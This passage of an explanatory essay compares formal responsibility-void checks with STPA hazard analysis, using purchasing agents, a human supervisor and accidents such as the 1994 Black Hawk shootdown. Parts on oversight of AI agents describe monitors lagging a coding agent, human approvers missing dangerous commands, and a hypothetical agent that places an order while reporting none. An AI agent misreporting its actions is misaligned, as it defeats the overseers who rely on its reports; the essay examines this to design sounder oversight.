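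The theorem applies only when there are exactly two outcomes. Naumov and Tao give a counterexample with a third outcome, "maybe". One agent moves first, and another then picks between two of the three outcomes. The second agent can always avoid whichever outcome occurs, so there are no voids, but no agent can force any of the three it chooses.

### The eight combinations

The purchasing agents choose at the same time, so their tree has a single decision point with eight branches, one for each combination of ordering and holding back.

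| Orders placed | Combinations | Total spent | Result | Who could have prevented it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $0 | No purchase | Any agent, by ordering |
| One | 3 | $6,000 | Account in credit | No harm to prevent |
| Two | 3 | $12,000 | Overdraft | Nobody |
| Three | 1 | $18,000 | Overdraft | Nobody |

Four of the eight combinations overdraw the account, and all four are voids. A can do no more to prevent an overdraft than hold back, and B and C can still overdraw the account together. The same is true for each of B and C.

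Each purchasing agent can guarantee a purchase but can't prevent overspending, the reverse of the missile rule, under which each officer can prevent a launch but can't guarantee one. The result also depends on how the owners combine their losses. If they treat "an overdraft or no purchase" as a single harm, the only acceptable outcome is exactly one order. Five combinations are then harmful, and all five are voids because no agent alone can guarantee that outcome.

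Some people will still feel that the agents that placed orders are to blame, and by Braham and van Hees's test of whether each agent did what it could, they are. But an agent can pass that test by not placing an order, and the other two can still overdraw the account, so assigning blame this way doesn't make an overdraft any easier to prevent.

### What two agents could have done together

No single agent could have prevented the overdraft, but any two could have. If A and B both hold back, C can spend at most $6,000. *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019) assigns responsibility to groups like this, called coalitions. A coalition is responsible for a harm that has happened if its members once had a joint strategy that would have prevented it, given what they knew, and no smaller group within the coalition had one. All three purchasing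 agents together don't qualify, because two are enough. Every overdraft therefore has three responsible coalitions: A and B, A and C, and B and C.

Coalitions can be less symmetrical than this. In the same paper, four community leaders visit a king. Two carry 1 and 3 grams of a poison, and two carry 3 and 5 grams of an antidote. Each gram of one cancels a gram of the other, but a surplus of 4 grams of either is fatal. All four leaders put what they carry into the king's wine, and he dies from 4 surplus grams of antidote. No leader alone could have ensured his survival whatever the others did. The leader with 5 grams could have ensured it together with any one of the others, and so could the other three together.

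Yazdanpanah and colleagues divide responsibility among individuals using the Shapley value, a standard formula from game theory. If the agents join a group one by one in random order, an agent's share is the chance that its arrival makes the group able to prevent the harm. The leader with 5 grams is responsible for half of the king's death, and the others for a sixth each.

The formula gives each purchasing agent a third of the responsibility, which is strange when only A and B have ordered. C held back, as it should have, but it gets the same share as the agents that spent the money because it belongs to two of the three coalitions that could have prevented the overdraft.

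These answers are precise and follow from the definitions, which may satisfy a logician, but three overlapping pairs don't settle whom an operations team should alert or what that agent should do. Knowing that some coalition could have prevented a harm also isn't very informative, because all the agents together could have prevented it if any combination of their choices avoids it.

Coalitions also work together better than real agents might. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) assumes that coalition members share what they know. In one example, two players choose heads or tails independently and must match. Neither can guarantee a match alone, but as a coalition they can, because the coalition knows what both members choose. Agents A and B would only need to agree to hold back to prevent an overdraft. But the system gives them no way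 to make that agreement, and if they always held back, neither would ever buy anything.

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, raise another objection to coalitions, that their members can end up in a "circle of blame". They instead ask who is responsible for the void itself. Suppose two factories act in turn, and either one's pollutant is enough to kill the fish in a river. If the first factory dumps its pollutant, the fish die and nobody is responsible, because the first factory couldn't have guaranteed that the second would hold back. But by holding back, the first factory could have guaranteed that someone would be responsible for any deaths, since the second could then have saved the fish. The first factory is therefore responsible for the void.

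Shi suggests that in real organisations, the party responsible for a void is often a manager who assigned the tasks or a body that set the rules. For AI agents, *Agents of Chaos* (2026) asks whether responsibility for an agent's actions should lie with its owner, the user who triggered them or the organisation that deployed it.

None of these parties appears in the tree for the purchasing agents, and adding them can remove the void from the model without preventing the harm. Suppose the owners move first and can choose a design with a shared spending limit that the agents can't exceed. The owners could then have prevented every overdraft, so the model no longer contains a void, even if they chose the design without a limit. For a safety check, it makes more sense to include only agents that can still act once the system is running.

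Coalitions are more useful for redesigning a system, because they show which agents need to act as one. When the three factories dump in order, the second and third are the only pair that can save the fish by working together from the start. Mohsen and Naumov find that putting these two under one company removes all four voids, while merging the first and second removes none. With the purchasing agents, putting any two under a single controller would be enough. *Responsible Mechanism Design* (Naumov, 2026) proposes a new field of research on designing collective decisions so that individuals are accountable for them.

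### Having the job and having the power

The following table shows the four combinations of whether someone has the job of preventing a harm and whether they have the power to prevent it.

| | Somebody can guarantee prevention | Nobody can guarantee prevention |
|---|---|---|
| **Somebody has the job** | An airliner's crew must decide when to brake, and can brake by hand. Both methods pass this. | The owners make agent A responsible for the total, but it can't stop B or C. A void check finds the void. STPA finds the problem by comparing A's duty with its control actions. |
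| **Nobody has the job** | Any of the groups testing the Milstar launch software could have run it with the real data tape. STPA finds this. A void check passes it. | The three purchasing agents as they stand. Both methods find this. |

It is easy to mistake a task nobody was assigned for a harm nobody could have prevented. Jiang and Naumov illustrate a void with a conference paper that has no reviewer because nobody on the programme committee was assigned to review it. By their formal definition, this is a void only if committee members can't review papers without being assigned. If any member could have reviewed the paper anyway, each of them could have prevented the failure, even though none had been assigned the task.

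The top left cell is safe only if the same agent has both the job of preventing the harm and the power to do so. Suppose agent A has the job of watching the total, while a payment program can refuse orders but has no instructions about when to do so. One agent is responsible for preventing an overdraft and another is able to, so separate checks for responsibility and ability could both pass. An STPA analyst would notice the mismatch by asking what A can do about an order from B. Yazdanpanah and colleagues suggest that their definition can also help show whether the duties an organisation assigns match what its agents can do.

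A controller can also appear to have both and still be too slow. Carlucci and colleagues describe monitoring that runs up to 30 minutes behind a coding agent, and warn that such delays can make a sound control action useless. A decision tree in which the monitor always acts immediately after the agent would show that the monitor could prevent the harm. To be accurate, the tree would have to include everything the agent can do in those 30 minutes.

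### Does removing voids concentrate power?

Putting several decisions under one controller removes voids by giving that controller more power. If every void-free design is an elected dictatorship, this may seem to be the only way to remove them. That would be a serious objection, because organisations often divide power on purpose.

As Shi points out, Montana removed the possibility of a responsibility void when it changed its clemency process. Many states have clemency boards to prevent corruption and favouritism by the governor, and Montana's dates from its constitution of 1889. When Beach's attorney petitioned for clemency, the board had already signalled that it would refuse, while the Governor supported his release. In December 2014, a bill in the state's House of Representatives proposed letting the Governor grant clemency whatever the board decided. The House approved it the following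 month, and the Governor granted Beach clemency in November 2015. The change gave the Governor the power to force either outcome, which the board existed to prevent.

One alternative is to widen the definition of responsibility. Shi also counts an agent as responsible if it could guarantee the outcome from the start, never lost that ability, and removed the last chance of avoiding the outcome. Under Montana's old rules, a board that turned Beach down would be responsible in this sense. Shi proves that when only two agents take turns, the two kinds of responsibility together leave no voids, but with three agents voids can return. Like Braham and van Hees's test, the wider definition identifies a board to blame without giving anyone the power to free an innocent prisoner.

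A better reply is that a safety check doesn't need a responsible agent for every outcome. Mohsen and Naumov require one only at the end points the designer has marked as harmful. When a launch is the only harm, the missile rule has no voids, and its three participants have the power to prevent a launch but not to cause one. Jiang and Naumov likewise argue in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* that the results about dictators hold only for particular classes of design.

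Dividing control can even increase the number of agents able to prevent a harm. In another example from Mohsen and Naumov, a company has six factories on three lakes. Each factory can reach two lakes, and it takes four loads to kill the fish in one. At first, one AI agent directs all six factories, so it alone is responsible if fish die. The company then divides the factories among three agents, giving each agent one of the first three factories to dump and one of the last three. After three loads, at most one lake is still in danger, and different agents control the two remaining factories that can reach it. Either agent can save the fish by sending its load elsewhere, so whenever fish die, two agents are responsible.

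This reply works when there is a safe option, such as not launching or using another lake. It doesn't help with a yes-or-no decision in which either answer could be harmful, such as whether to release a prisoner. To have someone responsible in both cases, a state needs someone who can force either answer. Montana's old rules accepted a possible void to limit the Governor's power, and a state could reasonably make the same choice again.

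The purchasing agents have more options because their two harms aren't the only possible outcomes. Suppose the owners add an approver, a fourth program that sees all the orders and can refuse any of them. The approver can prevent every overdraft, so the four voids disappear. But a new void appears when no agent places an order, because no agent could have guaranteed a purchase, as any of them could before. The approver might have refused the order, and it can't place one itself.

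The owners can fix this by limiting the approver's power so that it must accept one order whenever at least one arrives. Any purchasing agent can then guarantee a purchase again, and the approver can still prevent an overdraft by refusing the other orders. Each harm now has at least one agent able to prevent it, and no agent controls the whole decision. The approver has both the job of preventing overdrafts and the power to do so, provided that it sees the orders before the money leaves the account.

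## Finding how an assigned controller can still fail

An approver program can keep the three purchasing agents from overdrawing the account if it receives their orders in time. Suppose the owners give the job to a human supervisor instead. The supervisor can block all the orders by freezing the account at any time before they settle, but has no screen showing what the agents have ordered. The supervisor now has both the duty to prevent an overdraft and a command that can prevent it. In the last two steps of STPA, analysts look for ways that such a controller could still let the hazard happen.

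### When a freeze is unsafe

In step 3, analysts check each command against four ways of being unsafe, which Leveson and Thomas list as follows:

1. The controller doesn't give the command when the situation calls for it.
2. The controller gives the command in a situation where it leads to a hazard.
3. The controller gives a suitable command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The controller keeps a command going for too long or stops it too soon.

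They describe this list as provably complete, although one entry can cover several faults. For instance, a brake command during landing counts as given unsafely if it is too weak or if it brakes one side harder than the other. The last entry applies only to commands that have a duration. Switching off an aircraft's brake computer is a single act, so if the crew leave it off for too long, that counts as a fault in the separate command that switches it back on.

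A complete description of an unsafe control action names the controller, how the action is unsafe, the command, the context and the resulting hazard. An example for the supervisor would be "The supervisor does not give the freeze command when two or more orders are waiting to settle [H-1]", where H-1 is the hazard that the agents commit more money than the account holds.

The context matters most, since engineers would never include a command that was always unsafe. It has to describe the actual situation. If an analyst writes that the supervisor leaves the account open "because there seems to be only one order", the analyst has already given one explanation of the mistake and may never look for others. Writing that the supervisor leaves the account open "and causes an overdraft" gives the result but not when the supervisor should have acted.

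| Way of being unsafe | Example for the freeze command | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The supervisor doesn't freeze the account when two or more orders are waiting. | H-1 |
| Given | The supervisor freezes the account when one order or none is waiting. | None on the list |
| Wrong time | The supervisor freezes the account after two orders have settled. | H-1 |
| Wrong duration | Not applicable, because lifting the freeze is a separate command. | |

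The needless freeze in the second row doesn't correspond to any listed hazard. Leveson and Thomas treat this as a sign that the list of hazards may be incomplete. Here it is incomplete, because the owners listed going without goods as a loss, but their only hazard concerns overspending. Filling in the table has shown the analyst that they need a second hazard, H-2: the account is closed to orders it could pay for.

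The analysts then turn each unsafe control action into a constraint on the controller. The supervisor must freeze the account when two or more orders are waiting, must do so before they settle, and must not freeze it otherwise. These constraints apply even if there is a backup. The bank might decline the second order anyway, but in STPA the analysts assume the worst case, in which it doesn't.

### Why the supervisor might get it wrong

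In step 4, analysts write loss scenarios to explain how the hazard could still come about. The supervisor could fail in at least four ways:

- The decision rule may be flawed. The supervisor sees two orders, but the instructions say to freeze the account only in cases of suspected fraud.
- The process model may be wrong. The supervisor sees two orders and takes the second for a duplicate entry.
- Feedback may be missing or late. Nothing shows the supervisor the orders, or the list arrives after they have settled.
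- The command may not be carried out. The supervisor freezes the account in time, but the bank's software applies the freeze only to new orders.

Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, divides the causes slightly differently. He groups flawed rules with mistaken beliefs whenever the controller received correct feedback, and he separates commands that go astray from commands that arrive but don't have the intended effect. He reports that in eight years of trials, this approach always revealed causes that people had overlooked. He took part in many of those trials, and he says it is unclear whether the approach takes longer.

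Analysts have to keep asking why until they reach something a designer could change. In one of Leveson and Thomas's scenarios, an automatic brake doesn't engage after landing because its process model still shows the aircraft in flight. The touchdown signal never arrived, perhaps because the wheels were sliding on a wet runway or because a filter delayed the wheel-speed reading. A bare list of causes, such as "sensor failure", would be quicker to write but would hide accidents that need several causes at once.

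The analyst can easily find why the blind supervisor might fail. The constraints require a freeze in some situations and forbid it in others, and the supervisor can't tell these situations apart. An analyst who had used the supervisor's responsibilities to work out what feedback it needs would have noticed this earlier.

### Strategies that an agent can actually follow

Logicians face the same difficulty in the drawing-straws example, in which Bob picks one of two straws without knowing which is long. Drawing straws decided who got a seat on Northumberland County Council in England after a tied vote in 2017. Suppose that Bob gets the seat if he draws the long straw.

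Bob could be at either of two points in the decision tree. The left straw wins at one, and the right straw wins at the other. The backward calculation for fully informed agents marks both points because each offers Bob a winning pick, so he would wrongly count as responsible if he lost.

Yazdanpanah and colleagues avoid this result by counting only uniform strategies, which prescribe the same action in all states the agent can't tell apart. Bob has two of these, "pick left" and "pick right", and neither guarantees him the seat. An agent with a uniform strategy can still act differently in different states if it can tell them apart.

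Naumov and Tao build this restriction into the backward calculation. They now mark a decision point only if the same action leads to marked points from every point that looks the same to the agent. Picking left loses when the right straw is long, and picking right loses when the left straw is long, so neither of Bob's points is marked. Alice can't force a result either, so if Bob loses, the outcome is a responsibility void.

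They add a rule for agents that lose information along the way, such as a jury that a judge has told to ignore some evidence. Under this rule, they also mark any point where every available action leads to a marked point, because the agent doesn't need to know where it is.

In another version of the example, Bob can also concede, which always gives the seat to Alice. If he wins, he is responsible for winning, because he could have conceded. If he picks the short straw, nobody is responsible, because he could make sure of losing but not of winning.

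When agents have limited knowledge, a design still has no voids if every path includes a dictator who knows how to force either outcome. But this condition is no longer necessary, as Naumov and Tao show with an example of a void-free design in which one path has no such dictator.

### The blind supervisor passes

The supervisor acts after the purchasing agents have made their choices. Their orders can combine in eight ways, and the supervisor can respond to each combination by freezing the account or leaving it open, which gives 16 end points. Because the supervisor can't see the orders, all eight decision points look the same to it.

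| Orders waiting | Combinations | Account left open | Account frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | No harm | Needless freeze |
| One | 3 | No harm | Needless freeze |
| Two | 3 | Overdraft | Overdraft prevented |
| Three | 1 | Overdraft | Overdraft prevented |

Suppose first that an overdraft is the only harm. "Always freeze" is a uniform strategy, since it prescribes the same action everywhere, and it prevents every overdraft. The supervisor is therefore responsible at all four end points where an overdraft occurs. By adding the supervisor, the owners have removed every void, so the design passes the void check even though the supervisor knows nothing about the orders.

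An STPA analyst would object that the supervisor can't know when to freeze the account. The logician could answer that the supervisor doesn't need to know, because freezing it every time blocks all payments and so prevents any overdraft. This answer is correct for the problem as the owners stated it, since they asked only for a way to prevent overdrafts.

The answer changes if a needless freeze also counts as a harm. As with the conflicting duties in the air traffic plan, the logician has to treat "an overdraft or a needless freeze" as a single harm, because the supervisor could prevent each one separately.

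The supervisor has only two uniform strategies, and neither always avoids the combined harm. "Always freeze" fails in the four combinations with one order or none, and "never freeze" fails in the other four. The purchasing agents can't guarantee a good result either, because whatever one of them does, the others might hold back and the supervisor might freeze the account needlessly. All eight harmful end points are now voids.

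The owners can remove these voids by giving the supervisor a screen that shows the number of orders before they settle. The supervisor can then tell four situations apart, and the strategy "freeze if there are two or more orders" avoids both harms in every combination. This strategy is uniform because it depends only on what the supervisor can see. The screen doesn't have to show which agents placed the orders. A warning light that comes on at the second order would be enough.

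Logicians could use the same calculation to find out what kind of repair a design needs, by running it once with the information the supervisor really has and once as if the supervisor could see everything. If the design passes only the second time, better feedback would fix it. But suppose the owners also require that one order go through whenever any agent places one. With two orders waiting, a freeze blocks both, while leaving the account open overdraws it. Better feedback can't fix this, so the supervisor needs a different command, such as the approver's power to refuse individual orders.

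The blind supervisor is an example of a more general weakness in void checks. If someone can switch a system off before it does any damage, and the model has no penalty for doing so, then always switching it off prevents every harm the system could cause. The check then passes however little that person knows. A void check should therefore include what the system must still achieve, as well as what it must avoid. STPA can also miss this problem if the owners decide that a needless freeze isn't a loss, but an analyst who considers all four ways a control action can be unsafe will at least have asked them about it.

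### Feedback that arrives too late

The screen helps only if it updates in time. Suppose the orders settle an hour after the agents place them, but the report takes 75 minutes to reach the supervisor. While a freeze could still work, the screen stays blank whatever the agents have done. The supervisor can't tell the eight decision points apart, just as without a screen, so the same eight voids return.

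The supervisor also needs time to act on the report. If deciding takes 10 minutes and the bank needs another 5 to apply a freeze, the report has to arrive within 45 minutes of the orders. STPA analysts look for such limits when they write timing constraints. Leveson and Thomas require an automatic brake to act "within TBD seconds after touchdown", where TBD ("to be determined") marks a number the engineers still have to supply. The half-hour monitoring delays that Carlucci and colleagues describe would be harmless in some systems but would make control impossible in those with shorter time limits.

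To put the deadline into a game, a logician can divide the hour into five-minute steps. At each step, the supervisor either freezes the account or waits. A freeze takes effect one step later, and the report arrives at a fixed step. Until then, the supervisor can't distinguish between the eight possible combinations of orders. Afterwards, the supervisor can tell them apart by the number of orders. If enough steps remain, "wait for the report, then freeze if there are two or more orders" is a uniform strategy that avoids both harms. If the report comes too late, the supervisor can still choose when, or whether, to freeze the account, but can't base that choice on the orders.

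Computer scientists have studied delays like these in games between a controller and its surroundings. *On the Existence of Reactive Strategies Resilient to Delay* (2023) describes how to convert a game with a fixed delay into an ordinary game by adding a queue as long as the delay. *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (2025) covers real-time games in which commands take effect late, as the bank's freeze does, and distinguishes them from games in which the controller's information is out of date, as the supervisor's is.

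*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) is about shields, programs that correct another agent's unsafe actions. Its method relies on the fact that a controller that can stay safe under a long delay can also stay safe under a shorter one. This suggests that the logician can find a deadline by lengthening the delay one step at a time until the void check fails, then giving the engineers the longest delay that passed.

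### Supervisors in name only

Even if the model is right about what the supervisor sees and when, it may be wrong about what a person will do. A void check establishes that the supervisor has a strategy for preventing the harm, but not that the supervisor will notice the warning, understand it and act. If the account goes overdrawn anyway, the formal definition makes the supervisor responsible.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people in this position end up taking the blame. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a person acting as a moral crumple zone protects a technology's reputation by absorbing the blame for a system they had limited control over. After the accident at Three Mile Island, early news reports blamed the operators for shutting off pumps that were supplying cooling water. But the control room had no direct indicator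 of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them.

The Air France crash of 2009 is a harder case because the pilots failed even though, in a game model, they had time to act and an action that would have saved the aircraft. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours watching automatic systems, alarms were sounding around them, and the controls gave neither pilot any feel for what the other was doing.

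Elish points out that under the certification rules, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. A void check with a deadline could likewise wrongly count a handover as safe because the allotted time meets the requirement, even if it is too short in practice.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The software had misidentified the pedestrian, and the car's own emergency braking was off because Uber's software was in control. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that AI providers can shift liability onto users and contractors in a similar way by keeping a "human-in-the-loop".

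People seem ready to accept this shift. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked about 1,800 people in four studies to imagine a two-member bank team that had made a mistake with loans. When the human's teammate was an AI system, participants gave the human 7 to 14 more points of responsibility out of 100 than when the teammate was another person. They did so even when they imagined being that human. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated drone while an AI system limited them to six, four, two or one response. Participants with fewer options did not hold the AI or its developer more responsible. The mistakes in these studies were imagined or simulated, and people may judge a real accident differently.

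Direct evidence also shows that people miss dangers they could easily have stopped. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers who approved or refused a coding agent's commands. Partway through each session, one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. All of these testers would pass a void check, since they could see the command in time and stop it by refusing.

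Anthropic published these figures to support replacing routine human approval with an automatic check. The testers also had less to lose in a test environment than on their own projects. Still, the company says its real users approve 97% of such requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, but a habit of approving them would explain why testers got worse as the session went on.

Some faults are much harder to see than a dangerous command. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people use a coding agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect. The code passed the supplied tests, but the instructions warned that those tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects. When they missed one, they usually still rated their confidence in the code 4 or 5 out of 5.

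The 43 failures fit STPA's classes of loss scenario fairly well. In 34, the necessary feedback was missing because the participant never produced evidence that would have revealed the defect, although in 28 of those the participant had made some extra check. In five, the participant had the evidence but misread it, which left them with a wrong process model. In the last four, the participant recognised the defect but didn't manage to correct it. More reminders to check the code would probably have done little for most of these people, who were already checking it and needed help working out what to test.

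Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that leaving the final approval to users isn't enough to make them meaningfully responsible. The tasks in their study were short and low-stakes, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) cautions that research on how people oversee AI in real settings is only beginning. Some evidence from real use is more encouraging. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), experienced users let agents proceed without approval more often but also interrupt them more often. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans an agent proposes, compared with 3% of its individual requests. People may supervise better when they have fewer, more important decisions to make.

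Adding agents can make oversight harder. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation", in which agents act faster than people can review and each additional agent adds to the load. Thomas lists too much feedback as a common cause of inadequate feedback. A supervisor who can keep track of three purchasing agents might learn very little from a screen showing the orders of 300.

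The source of the feedback matters too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a human in the loop is a meaningful safeguard only if that person can independently see what happens in it. In the game model, if an agent can place an order while reporting none, a supervisor who relies on the agents' reports can't distinguish this from a case where no order was placed. The supervisor's screen should therefore get its figures from the bank.

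To find out how much depends on the supervisor, the owners can rerun the void check assuming the supervisor always leaves the account open. With the purchasing agents, all four overdraft voids come back, so the design depends entirely on one person's attention. A program would be more dependable for a rule as simple as freezing the account at two orders. The supervisor could then spend the time deciding which blocked orders to release.

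## Checking shared and overlapping authority

If the owners take that advice, two controllers can act on the shared account. A program freezes it when a second order arrives, and a supervisor decides which of the blocked orders to release. The account could still be overdrawn even if both follow their instructions. Suppose the program counts only new orders, but the supervisor believes it will block anything the balance can't cover. The supervisor releases two $6,000 orders, and both go through.

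An analyst who examined the program and the supervisor separately might find nothing wrong with either, because the danger comes from each one's assumptions about the other.

### Boundaries and overlaps

Leveson cites Leplat's suggestion that accidents are most likely where controllers share a process or run neighbouring ones. At one steelworks, accidents were frequent at the boundary between the blast furnace and transport departments. A signal that told transport workers the state of the furnace stopped working, and it stayed broken because each department was waiting for the other to fix it. If either department could have repaired it, this happened without a responsibility void.

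Overlapping authority has also contributed to accidents. In one study of the steel industry, 67% of the technical incidents that damaged equipment or property happened in areas where people worked jointly, although these were only a small part of all work areas. An Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore after the pilot turned off his flight director, a guidance system, and assumed that the copilot would do the same. If both had been off, the automatic throttle would have controlled the aircraft's speed. Because the copilot's was still on, the aircraft went into a different descent mode, which contributed to the crash.

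Controllers who share a process can also give conflicting commands. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had an onboard collision avoidance system, TCAS, whose advice conflicted with the air traffic controller's instructions. One crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. Leveson points out that the aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS, or if both had followed the controller. The crews needed a shared rule about which advice took priority.

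In a simple game model of the collision, each crew can climb or descend, and the aircraft collide if both do the same. The model contains a void because neither crew can guarantee a miss on its own. But it would contain the same void if nobody had advised the crews. To find the actual fault, a logician would have to add both advisers to the model and allow the crews to follow different ones.

### Who was watching the helicopters?

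Leveson's longest example of confused authority is an accident over northern Iraq on 15 April 1994. Two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. The weather was clear, the pilots were experienced, and the military had an elaborate control structure to prevent this kind of accident.

The aircraft belonged to an operation protecting Kurdish refugees, which included a no-fly zone north of the 36th parallel. Controllers aboard an AWACS, a converted airliner full of radar equipment, directed air traffic. One, the en route controller, handled aircraft flying to and from the zone, and another handled aircraft inside it. The en route controller was supposed to hand each aircraft over when it crossed the border.

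In practice, the controllers didn't hand over helicopters, because most flew only to Zakhu, a village just inside the border, and two handovers in a few minutes seemed a waste of effort. On the day of the accident, the Black Hawks stopped at Zakhu and then flew on, deep into the zone. Their pilots radioed that they were going from "Whiskey" to "Lima", but the en route controller didn't know which town "Lima" was and didn't look it up. Mountains then hid the helicopters from radar, and their symbol eventually disappeared from the controllers' screens.

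The F-15s then arrived to search the zone for hostile aircraft. They and the helicopters were on different radio frequencies, so neither crew could hear the other. When the lead pilot reported a radar contact, the controller for the zone said nothing was there. After a second report, the en route controller confirmed a contact but didn't mention that it might be friendly. The lead pilot flew past to look, mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters, and announced that he was "engaged", after which both F-15s fired.

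The people involved had incompatible ideas about who was in charge of what:

| Question | What people believed |
|---|---|
| Who tracked unidentified aircraft in the zone? | The surveillance officer thought her area stopped at the 36th parallel, outside the zone. Other controllers thought she covered both sides of it. |
| Who was controlling the helicopters? | The en route controller had kept them, but thought they were still near the border. The controller for the zone had never spoken to them. |
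| Who could authorise an attack? | The commander's representative on the AWACS expected the pilots to ask him. Some pilots thought they could decide for themselves if a threat was imminent. |
| Who told the fighter pilots where helicopters were going? | Senior staff may have assumed that the AWACS passed on the helicopters' plans. Its controllers didn't use the code names in which the crews reported them. |

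Leveson warns that some of this testimony may be self-serving, because the witnesses feared being court-martialled. But the confusion went well beyond the people on duty that day. The AWACS mission crew commander testified that nobody had the specific job of monitoring helicopters in the zone. An instructor had told the crew about the helicopters but said to ignore them.

The organisation above them had a similar gap. An Army base ran the helicopters and an Air Force base ran everything else, and the two shared a commander only at a much higher level. The task force's commander had personally approved the Black Hawks' trip with important visitors aboard, but nobody passed the details to the Air Force staff who briefed the pilots. Leveson cites Faverge's suggestion that two groups find it harder to communicate when more levels of management separate them from their common manager, which might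 explain this failure.

A void check that listed only the shootdown as a harm would find no void. The wingman took all his orders from the lead pilot, so if the model assumes obedience, the lead pilot could have kept both aircraft from firing. That result is correct, but it would do little to help anyone prevent the next accident.

The result changes if letting a hostile aircraft through also counts as a harm. If the pilot can't tell friendly helicopters from hostile ones, neither "always fire" nor "never fire" avoids both harms. Like the supervisor who couldn't see the orders, the pilot needs better information, which the AWACS was there to provide. After the accident, the military required AWACS controllers to watch the whole zone and regularly broadcast the positions of friendly helicopters to all aircraft.

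The official investigation identified 130 factors in the accident. The military court-martialled only one person, the senior director of the AWACS's weapons controllers, and the court acquitted him. Leveson observes that learning more about an accident makes it harder to hold one person responsible but easier to find ways to prevent future accidents.

### Checking how controllers coordinate

Ordinary STPA can find faults like these. In a 2025 MIT thesis, Wataru Suzuki applied it to a plan to automate high-speed trains in Japan and found that spoken instructions and signals could conflict and delay the driver's response. Another 2025 analysis from MIT found that some clinical rules in software used by the US Department of Veterans Affairs had no owner. But STPA examines one controller's command at a time, so analysts have to notice for themselves when a command is dangerous only in combination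 with another controller's. Two of Leveson's doctoral students at MIT extended the method to help with this.

Johnson observes in *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination* (2017) that when controllers' decisions depend on one another, safety depends partly on how well they coordinate. His extension, STPA-Coordination, adds steps in which analysts look for ways that flawed coordination could lead to unsafe control actions. They work from a list of nine coordination elements, including authority, communication, predictability and common understanding.

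These four questions are enough to expose the problem with the shared account. The analyst would ask whether the program or the supervisor has the final say over a blocked order, and whether each is informed of what the other has done. The analyst would also ask whether the supervisor can predict what the program will do with a released order. In the example, the program does nothing with it, which the supervisor didn't expect. Finally, the analyst would ask whether both use "orders waiting" in the same sense. The program was counting only new orders, while the supervisor thought the count included all of them.

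Johnson tested STPA-Coordination on plans to fly unmanned aircraft alongside other military and civil traffic. He found that it gave additional insight into dangerous scenarios and how to prevent them, compared with an official hazard analysis. He also adapted it for accident investigation and applied it to a 2003 case in which a Patriot missile hit a friendly aircraft in Iraq. Both comparisons favoured his own method, so they would be more convincing if independent analysts had repeated them.

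More recent studies have applied STPA-Coordination to people working with autonomous machines. They include Pennington, Johnson and colleagues' *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination* (2025) and Matarazzo's *Safety-driven Concept Development using System Theoretic Process Analysis Extended for Coordination* (2025), which analyzes an early design for autonomous satellites. Matarazzo's analysis of a single relationship between a controller and the controller below it produced 139 design constraints, which give a designer a lot of guidance but also take a lot of work to produce.

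In *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026) observed real operators during a five-day Norwegian course in which trainees flew up to three drones at once. Trainees alternated between the roles of mission operator, who gives the drones their tasks, and vehicle operator, who handles jobs such as launching and landing. Sometimes, especially when switching roles, operators couldn't tell whether a colleague had given them an order or only a suggestion. This delayed tasks and left them with different expectations.

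The researchers recommend that the interface show who has authority over what, and that training cover the difference between orders and suggestions. Both roles were well defined, and the confusion arose as people moved between them, so an organisation chart wouldn't have revealed the problem.

### Searching for unsafe combinations

Kopeikin's extension, STPA-Teaming, searches for dangerous combinations of commands. Kopeikin's *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024) covers machines that work together more like a human team, in which members change roles, hand over authority and help one another. *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) examined 101 interactions between controllers in aerospace systems. In that sample, systems not yet in service tended to have more of these complex interactions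 than systems already in use, though the researchers caution that the sample doesn't represent all systems.

The analyst starts the search by listing combinations of the controllers' actions. Suppose the program and the supervisor can each freeze the account and each release an order. Each of these four actions either happens or doesn't, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. The analyst then asks whether each combination would lead to a hazard in any context. For example, it is harmless for neither controller to freeze the account when one order is waiting, but dangerous when two are.

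The analyst lists timing cases separately. In each case, one controller starts or stops a command before the other starts or stops a different one. Two controllers with two commands give eight cases, which matter most when one controller takes over from another.

The procedure looks for four problems with authority: gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (2025), describe a common mismatch in which one agent has the authority to do something but another is responsible for the outcome. The shootdown contained examples of all four, and the shared account could too:

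| Problem | In the shootdown | With the shared account |
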